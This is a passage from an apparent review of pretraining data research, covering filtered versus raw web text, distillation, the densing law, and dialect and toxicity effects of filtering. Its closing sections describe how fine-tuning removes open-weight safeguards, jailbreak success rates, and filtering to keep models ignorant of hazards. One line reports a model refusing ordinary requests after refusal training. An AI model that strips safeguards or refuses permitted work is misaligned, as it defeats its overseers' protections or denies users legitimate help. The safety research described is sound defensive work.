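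It is harder to tell how much comes from the generator's own knowledge. A 27-billion-parameter generator did no better than one with 1 billion, which suggests that this knowledge isn't the main cause. But by Aynetdinov and colleagues' count, the smaller generator, Gemma 3 1B, had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as many as the models trained on its text. It could therefore still have added a good deal of information that wasn't in the source page.

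Two other experiments show that a model can improve by training on altered text that contains no outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on only their 200 million tokens, then had it generate text. A new model of the same size, trained on both the generated text and the original tokens, reached a loss of about 3.43, well below the first model's 3.57. Chai and Xiong kept the words the same but split them into different tokens on each pass, which lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per byte after 16 passes but raised it slightly after four or fewer. Some of the benefit of rephrasing may likewise come from showing the model familiar material in a new form. Niklaus and colleagues' runs were too short to test this, because they compared rewritten pages with ordinary web text rather than with many repeats of the same pages.

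## Can a smaller model on better data match a larger one?

Better text helps a small model, but it usually helps a larger one too, so whether the small model can catch up depends on what the larger one trained on. Three groups of researchers have trained models of two sizes on both weaker and better text, which allows a direct comparison.

### Small models on good text, large models on poor text

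In Penedo and colleagues' RefinedWeb experiment, cleaning the small model's text closed most of the gap between it and the larger model on raw text:

(56.2 − 52.7) / (57.4 − 52.7) = 3.5 / 4.7 = 74%

The small model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 27 billion tokens, while the larger one had 3 billion parameters and trained on 60 billion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens to estimate compute shows that the small model used 15% as much as the larger one.

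The same calculation applies to DCLM, with C4 as the weaker text. It also applies to the German models of Aynetdinov and colleagues, with random web pages as the weaker text and their strictly filtered "dense core" as the better one.

| | RefinedWeb: 1B and 3B | DCLM: 1.4B and 6.9B | German: 350M and 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, weaker text | 52.7% | 23.7 | 34.4% |
| Small model, better text | 56.2% | 31.1 | 39.2% |
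| Large model, weaker text | 57.4% | 34.2 | 36.8% |
| Large model, better text | 59.8% | 41.0 | 42.0% |
| Share of the gap closed | 74% | 70% | 197% |
| Small model's share of compute | 15% | 4% | 35% |

The small model overtook the larger one only in the German experiment. Both German models trained on 100 billion tokens, whereas the larger models in the other two experiments also trained on more text than the small ones, which widened the gap. However, Penedo and colleagues' small model scored 56.2% when trained on RefinedWeb, about the same as the 55.9% their 3-billion-parameter model scored when trained on OSCAR 2022, whose publishers had not removed duplicates.

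The larger model led by 3.6, 9.9 and 2.7 points when both sizes trained on the better text, and by 4.7, 10.5 and 2.5 points when both trained on the weaker text. The better text thus raised both sizes' scores by similar amounts, and the smaller models matched larger ones only when the larger ones had trained on weaker text.

### The German result after fine-tuning

Aynetdinov and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on 52,000 German instructions with answers. They then gave each model 1,000 new prompts and had three language models judge whether the responses were correct.

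| Model | Pre-training text | Average of six tests | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | Random, 100 billion tokens | 34.4% | 9.1% |
| 350M | Dense core, 100 billion | 39.2% | 14.4% |
| 350M | Dense core, 200 billion | 40.2% | 19.7% |
| 1B | Random, 100 billion | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| 1B | Dense core, 100 billion | 42.0% | 24.0% |
| 1B | Dense core, 200 billion | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Many languages, 2 trillion | 39.8% | 30.8% |

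With 100 billion training tokens each, the small model trained on the dense core scored higher in the six tests than the larger model trained on random pages, but it gave fewer correct responses after fine-tuning. It gave more only when its training run was twice as long, which still took 30% less compute than the larger model's. That 1.7-point lead could be chance, since there were only 1,000 prompts. One of the three judges, a Qwen model, marked 126 of the larger model's responses correct and only 117 of the small model's.

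The comparison with Google's Gemma 3 1B shows more clearly that benchmark averages can mislead. The small German model scored slightly higher than Gemma on the six tests, but Gemma answered far more prompts correctly after both had the same fine-tuning. Aynetdinov and colleagues think Gemma had learned useful skills from English text, but that these showed only when it had to follow instructions.

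### A larger model that lost

Poor training data may even make a model perform worse than one half its size. Le Scao and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of OSCAR, and it averaged 47.1% over 27 tasks. OpenAI's Curie, which they assumed had 6.7 billion parameters, averaged 49.3%. They attributed their model's lower score to the poor quality of OSCAR's English text.

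This is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons. OpenAI hadn't confirmed Curie's size or its number of training tokens, and the larger model was a by-product of engineering tests. The version of Curie used in the comparison was called text-curie-001, a name OpenAI later listed among models fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, so post-training may explain part of its lead.

### The famous cases

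Three older comparisons did much to popularize the idea that small models can beat large ones. In each, the models differed in more than the quality of their training text.

| Smaller model | Larger model | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Gopher, 280 billion | Nearly five times as many training tokens, and a different optimizer |
| LLaMA-13B | GPT-3, 175 billion | More than three times as many tokens, and a newer architecture |
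| phi-1, 1.3 billion | StarCoder, 15.5 billion | Text written by GPT-3.5, fine-tuning on short exercises, and a focus on Python |

Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher because it trained on more text. The two models used nearly the same sources and the same amount of compute, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of data quality.

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* (2023) that their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests with about a quarter of the compute. Much of that advantage could also come from the larger quantity of training data. Under the Chinchilla law, the smaller model's loss would be 0.09 higher than GPT-3's if both had trained on 300 billion tokens of equally good text. With LLaMA's trillion tokens, the difference falls to between 0.015 and 0.04, depending on which estimate of the law's constants is right. That leaves a fairly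 small gap for better text and a better design to close.

Phi-1 outscored StarCoder on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, only after its last stage of training. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, first trained the model on filtered Python code and on textbooks written by GPT-3.5. It then solved 29% of the HumanEval problems, compared with StarCoder's 34%. Fine-tuning on short Python exercises, also written by GPT-3.5, raised its score to 51%.

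The same paper has a better test of the data itself. A model with 350 million parameters scored 12% on HumanEval after training on unfiltered code, 18% on filtered code, and 20% on filtered code plus the machine-written textbooks. Filtering helped a lot, but not enough to match a model 40 times larger.

### DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues trained their largest model on 2.6 trillion tokens. Its results against other models of about the same size show how much can vary when size does not:

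| Model | Training tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 1 trillion | 44.1 | 27.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8% |
| MAP-Neo 7B | 4.5 trillion | 50.2 | 57.1% |
| DCLM 7B | 2.6 trillion | 57.1 | 63.7% |
| Gemma 8B | 6 trillion | 57.8 | 64.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 57.6 | 66.2% |
| Phi-3 7B | not published | 61.0 | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | not published | 57.5 | 71.9% |

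Llama 3 8B was trained with 6.6 times as much compute as DCLM's model but scored only 2.5 points higher on MMLU and half a point higher on CORE. On these tests, better data made up for most of the extra training.

DCLM's model also matches the much larger 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on MMLU. LLaMA scored 63.4% and took about five times the compute to train. DCLM's filter favors text containing questions with lettered answers, which may explain part of the result.

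The training procedure also helped. Li and colleagues ran the final phase of training twice, for 200 billion and 270 billion tokens, and averaged the parameters of the two resulting models. Both runs used a stricter quality cutoff and added mathematical text. The model was still weaker at code and mathematics than its competitors. After fine-tuning on public instruction sets, its responses won 16.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test, against 22.9% for Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. Meta did its own post-training, so the gap partly reflects differences in post-training data.

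They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 4.3 trillion tokens of DCLM text, code and mathematics. It outperformed both Gemma 2B and Qwen2 1.5B.

### What recent small models owe to larger ones

The strongest small models now learn partly from larger "teacher" models, a method called distillation. A small model's high score may therefore come from its teacher's training rather than from its own web text.

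*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares reinforcement learning with distillation on two copies of the same Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, brought one copy's score on a 2024 mathematics competition to 47.0%. Distillation, which meant fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by the much larger R1, brought the other's to 72.6%. Pre-training was identical, so it can't explain the difference of more than 25 points.

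A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the same competition, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o scored 9.3%. GPT-4o had not learned to write out long chains of reasoning as R1 does. The smaller model did better on this one type of task mostly because of post-training and the teacher model.

Comparisons of base models, which have only been through pre-training, avoid this problem to some extent. Alibaba reported in 2025 that Qwen3 base models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 base models roughly twice their size. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on twice as many tokens, so each pair used similar compute. The Chinchilla law predicts that Qwen3 14B would have a loss 0.02 to 0.03 above that of Qwen2.5 32B. Something besides the number of tokens must therefore have helped, possibly the changes to the data mix or the architecture, or the use of earlier Qwen models to write some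 of the new text.

The German models are the best recent case for filtered web text. Aynetdinov and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 230 billion tokens, repeating the dense core and 6 billion tokens of news. These are its average scores on the German tests, beside those of other base models:

| Model | Training tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|
| German model, 1B | 230 billion | 44.5% |
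| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | 37.9% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 4 trillion | 42.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36 trillion | 44.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 trillion | 46.6% |

The German model nearly matched the larger Qwen3 1.7B with less than a hundredth of the training tokens. However, the tests were only in German, and the other models divided their training and parameters among many languages, so the result doesn't show that the German model is as capable as Qwen3 1.7B overall.

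Even here, a larger model helped, because the dense core's classifiers learned from ratings that Llama 3.3 70B gave to 500,000 pages. The ratings pass on the larger model's judgment of which pages are good, but none of its text. The quality of that judgment may matter, since Aynetdinov and colleagues blame weaker rating models for the poor results of Aleph Alpha's filter. DCLM's classifier used no ratings of web pages, but many of its positive examples were answers written by GPT-4.

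### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly small models are catching up. They define a model's density as

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Dividing it by the model's actual size gives the model's density, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The estimates of effective size came from training a series of small reference models, fitting one curve from size to loss and another from loss to test scores, and reading the curves backwards from score to size.

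Among open models released from early 2023 onwards, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about twelvefold in a year.

The main objection is that density ignores how long a model trained. Suppose the reference models train on 1 trillion tokens. Under the published Chinchilla constants, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of the same text reaches the same loss as a reference model with about 80 billion parameters. Its density is 80 divided by 8, or about 10, even though neither its text nor its design is better. With the re-fitted constants, its density is about 3. Developers greatly lengthened their training runs in these years, so part of the trend must come from extra compute.

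Density also depends on the tests. A model gets a larger effective size if it has practiced a benchmark's format or learned from a strong teacher. But distillation alone doesn't guarantee high density. Xiao and colleagues checked small models that developers had made by shrinking or distilling larger ones, and most were less dense than the originals.

The trend can't continue forever, because a fixed number of parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. It is useful for describing how quickly small open models improved on common benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why.

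### Which abilities need size?

A larger model's advantage is clearest on rare facts. If a model can store about 2 bits per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li measured, better data can change which facts it stores and how quickly it learns them, but a larger model can still store more.

Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024) describe a striking example in *Phi-4 Technical Report*. Microsoft's phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained largely on machine-written text. These are its scores beside two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-4o, which produced some of its training data:

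| Test | phi-4 14B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 75.6 | 80.0 | 74.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 42.9 | 49.0 | 50.6 |
| MMLU | 84.8 | 79.9 | 85.3 | 88.1 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on mathematics and science but correctly answered almost none of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA. Post-training had taught it to decline questions when unsure, which lowered its SimpleQA score further. The two Qwen2.5 models are a better test of size because they belong to the same family. The larger one got nearly twice as many obscure facts right but scored only 4.4 points higher on MATH.

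Reasoning on well-defined problems seems to depend heavily on training data, including data written by teacher models. Phi-4 and the distilled DeepSeek models both did well on mathematics at small sizes. Size still matters for reasoning, since the larger distilled models did better than the smaller ones.

The German experiment separates some simpler abilities. After 100 billion tokens, these were the scores of the small model on filtered text and the larger one on random pages:

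| Test | 350M, dense core | 1B, random pages |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 50.6% | 44.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.4% | 27.5% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 45.9% | 41.8% |
| MMLU | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| HellaSwag | 41.1% | 41.6% |
| LAMBADA | 37.6% | 38.8% |

The small model's lead came from school and university subjects, which the filter favored. It was slightly behind on HellaSwag, which tests everyday situations, and on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a story passage. Doubling the small model's training raised its HellaSwag score to 43.2% but did not change its LAMBADA score. The larger model scored 40.3% on LAMBADA when it was also trained on the dense core, so size seems to matter more for keeping track of a story.

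These experiments didn't test long inputs, because the German models could take only 2,048 tokens at a time. Li and colleagues extended DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens with another 100 billion tokens of training, which shows that the length a model can accept depends partly on its training. But a model that accepts a long input doesn't necessarily use it well. In Nvidia's published results for RULER, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat the 8-billion-parameter version by 94.8% to 87.4% on inputs of 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the smaller model scored higher, by 77.0% to 66.6%. Size evidently helps at moderate lengths but can't make up for training that works poorly at the longest ones.

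### How much of AI progress comes from data?

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, and the improvement in small models is part of this trend. Researchers call the trend algorithmic progress, but the term often includes better data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines results from many benchmarks to place models on a single scale of ability, even when they took different tests, and then compares ability with training compute. According to a summary published by the research organization Epoch AI, the training compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of about six each year. In this method, "software" means everything other than compute that improves ability, including data, architecture, training settings and post-training, so the sixfold figure can't be divided among them.

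Other estimates differ widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year for pre-training from 2012 to 2023. For 2023 to 2025, with post-training included, it gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This is the rate at which later models catch up with an ability that an earlier model reached. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the high figure depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute for their ability and so make later models look unusually efficient. This is a good objection if the aim is to measure progress among the most efficient models.

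Definitions of algorithmic progress also vary. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that it accounts for 60% to 80% of overall AI progress, but counts spending on data separately. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and data, so by its definition some algorithmic progress is simply training on more text.

Companies' own figures don't isolate the effect of data either. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. By the 6ND estimate, 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train a model with 500 billion parameters on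 about 33 trillion tokens.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic said it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated this compute. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have used more. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of about 10²⁷ operations for one of them, Claude Mythos. These figures show that compute alone is a poor guide to ability, but Anthropic's efficiency could have come from better text, better training methods or both.

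Pre-training loss does not reflect the effects of later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. OpenAI measured it on unpublished text from its own codebase. Training on more or better code would lower that loss, but so would a larger model or a better architecture.

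Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, isolated the effect of data. They took a publicly known training recipe and a public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the corpora from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

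At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, which means they were mostly independent and newer data helped old recipes about as much as new ones. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data accounts for about two-thirds of that on a logarithmic scale.

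The annual rate is far below Ho and colleagues' sixfold, partly because Patel and Han left out post-training and larger scales. Patel and Han's largest runs used half the compute of DCLM's smallest. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text, and that many design improvements matter mainly because they make large training runs possible. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale, and notes that some such advances help small models little. The 12-fold gain is therefore good evidence that data drove most of the improvement in small models on these tests, but data's share at the scale of Claude or GPT could be much lower.

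## What does a model lose when its data is filtered?

A model can't learn from text that a filter has removed. A filter that raises average scores may therefore leave a model worse at certain dialects, subjects or tasks. Most of these losses are accidental, but developers can also filter out text to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject.

### Whose writing disappears?

C4's builders deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene words compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with a version made without that step. The filter removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

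In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages sorted into 50 groups by topic, only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a check of 50 deleted pages, 22% of those with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

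Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect, using a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. The list explains only part of the shortage of African American English in C4. Pages in that dialect made up 0.07% of the final dataset, and by the same figures they would have made up only about 0.11% without the list.

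A quality classifier can have similar effects without any list of words. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which scores text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, then compared the scores with facts about each school and its area. With the other factors held fixed, each of these differences went with an average score about one point higher on a scale of 0 to 100:

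- 14 percentage points more of the county's population in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a college degree
- local homes worth twice as much
- four times as many students at the school

Each effect is small, but they add up. Suppose one school's county is 60 percentage points more urban than another's, 30 percentage points more of the local adults have degrees, and home values and student numbers are both four times as high. The first school's articles would score about 9 points higher on average.

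Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style had larger effects on the scores of individual articles. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and doubling an article's length added 9 points.

The filter's scores also had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. For essays from an English-language exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score much better than the examiners' marks did. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning nonfiction, and even lower than amateur fan fiction.

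Neither audit trained a model, so neither shows how much worse a model gets at handling the missing kinds of writing. A filter like GPT-3's did poorly in DCLM, and a classifier trained on other examples would have different biases.

### Less toxic, but worse at recognizing toxicity

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) started with a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list. They scored its pages with Perspective API, a tool that rates text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats and obscenity, and made several versions by removing pages that scored above different thresholds. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version.

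To measure toxic output, the researchers gave the models prompts likely to produce it and scored the continuations. To measure how well the models recognise toxic text, they fine-tuned each one on the same labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. The changes below are relative to the model trained on unfiltered text.

| Pages removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Question answering |
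|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved the model's toxic output but made the model worse at recognizing toxicity, mainly in difficult cases. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on the last round of DynaHate, a set of examples designed to fool classifiers, but only from 91.1% to 90.2% on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups.

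C4's word list reduced toxic output by 25.6%, about as much as the 0.7 threshold did, but it removed 21% of the text instead of 14%. Dodge and colleagues found harmless pages among the deletions, so a toxicity classifier seems the better tool, although Perspective API also labels some harmless text as toxic.

The lower question-answering scores might result from training on less text, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. But a quality filter that kept 73% of C4 raised those scores by 1.2%, so the amount of text probably isn't the only cause. The same filter made the models' output 11% more toxic. This may be partly because books, which scored high on quality, had the most profanity and sexual content in The Pile. That can't be the only reason, because removing the highest-quality pages also raised toxic output, by 9.7%.

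### Can toxic text make a model easier to clean up?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that developers should judge toxic training text by its effect on the finished model. A language model represents concepts as directions in a space of internal activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

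entanglement = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

If a model has seen little toxic text, the direction that represents toxicity may overlap heavily with the directions for unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity would then damage those concepts too. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern's direction overlapped less with others as the pattern became more common in the training data.

They tested the idea with 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. To reduce toxicity, they then tried adding an instruction to be respectful. They also tried steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxicity direction as it writes, and preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. The table shows toxicity on ToxiGen prompts (from 0 to 100) and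 loss on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic and had much lower loss than the C4 model with strong steering. Strong steering almost eliminated toxicity in the 4chan model but raised its perplexity from about 14 to 25. Steering gave worse results when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

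Some treatments benefited less. After ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, toxicity was 39.3 for the C4 model and 37.6 for the 4chan model. With strong steering, prompts designed to break a model's safeguards succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, but the test used only 200 prompts, so the difference could be chance.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested only one small model size and one forum, which is too little to support their claim of a definitive answer on filtering toxic text. The benefit of including 4chan data also depends on steering the model after pre-training. A developer who publishes a model's parameters can't make users keep the steering on, and without it the 4chan model is the more toxic one.

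### Two corpora that swap places

Filtering data for a few benchmarks may not improve other abilities, but corpora can favor different skills even when nobody has tailored them to a test. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) compares the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with the BabyLM corpus, a mixture that includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. Sentences average about 20 words in *Britannica* and 7.5 in BabyLM.

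They trained models with 58 million to 705 million parameters on 10 million or 37 million words of each corpus. One test, BLiMP, asks which of two nearly identical sentences is grammatical. Another, Entity Tracking, describes a series of changes, such as objects moving between boxes, and asks for the final state. Guessing would score 50% on the first and 20% on the second. These are the scores of 58-million-parameter models distilled from larger ones trained on the same corpus:

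| Training text | Grammar | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| *Britannica*, 10 million words | 64.7% | 37.1% |
| BabyLM, 10 million words | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| *Britannica*, 37 million words | 66.0% | 21.8% |
| BabyLM, 37 million words | 76.3% | 17.1% |

Models trained on BabyLM did better on grammar than models trained on *Britannica* in all 20 comparisons, across model types, corpus sizes and two random seeds. The *Britannica* models did better on tracking in 18. BabyLM's text splits into 37% more tokens for the same number of words, so Vaira and colleagues repeated four of the comparisons with equal amounts of training. The BabyLM models still did better on grammar in all four, and the *Britannica* models did better on tracking in three.

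The evidence on grammar is stronger than the evidence on tracking. With 37 million words, both tracking scores in the table are close to chance, so the gap there is little evidence of a real difference in ability. The gap at 10 million words is large only with distillation. Without it, the scores were 26.1% for *Britannica* and 23.1% for BabyLM. Vaira and colleagues suggest that long passages about one subject help a model follow a changing situation, but with only two corpora they couldn't separate this effect from other differences between them. A developer who tested only grammar would still have missed *Britannica*'s advantage in tracking.

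### Removing knowledge on purpose

Developers usually try to suppress dangerous knowledge after pre-training, for example by teaching a model to refuse certain questions. If they publish the model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps can often undo these safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent a model from learning the dangerous information.

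They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without pages related to biological hazards. Their stronger filter used only a list of keywords and removed 8.4% of pages from the main stage and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. The weaker filter also used a classifier to check the flagged pages in the final stage, and removed only 5% of pages there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

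The main test was WMDP-Bio, which consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, close to the 50% that the unfiltered model was trained to reach. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that left the options out of the prompt and scored full answers.

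On that second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. When the options were visible, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but filtering suppressed the knowledge less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. Filtering didn't noticeably lower scores on MMLU subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading.

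The filtered models were much harder to retrain, and were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, but restored none of what filtering had removed. However, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the amount used in pre-training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filtered models would resist much more fine-tuning.

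Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a research abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false documents about the subject to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores.

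### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole pages also discards harmless text, and a page that passes the filter may still contain a few sentences on the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

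A small classifier marked the medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu. One version of the method let the model read these tokens but did not train it to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a slowdown:

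slowdown = compute used with filtered text / compute needed with unfiltered text for the same loss on medical text

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering slowed the learning of medicine about 30-fold, and replacing medical tokens with placeholders slowed it more than 7,000-fold. Both figures grew with model size because larger unfiltered models kept learning medicine faster than filtered ones. The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation, since compute-optimal models in this size range differ by less than 900-fold in compute.

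The other tests also showed a large effect. The token-filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams. They scored slightly lower than the unfiltered model on biology and showed no visible loss on other subjects. Their answers to common health questions were 10 to 20 times less likely to be correct than the unfiltered model's. Some of these answers were fluent but false, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still give advice about it.

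Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter cutoff can compensate for a poor classifier, but it removes more useful text. Rathi and Radford also warn that very large models might learn a subject from the few examples that any filter misses.

Fine-tuning on medical text eventually restored the missing knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as many tokens after placeholder filtering as after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took 1.5 times as many as after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for filtering whole pages over post-training methods, but the two studies used different subjects, tests and post-training methods, so their figures aren't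 directly comparable. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pre-training, so the growing slowdown doesn't mean the knowledge becomes proportionally harder to restore.

Unlike removing toxic text, removing medical tokens did not make the models harder to control. After training to refuse health questions, the model with placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, whereas toxic remarks often use words that also appear in harmless text. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so training them to answer questions about one and refuse those about the other would be harder.
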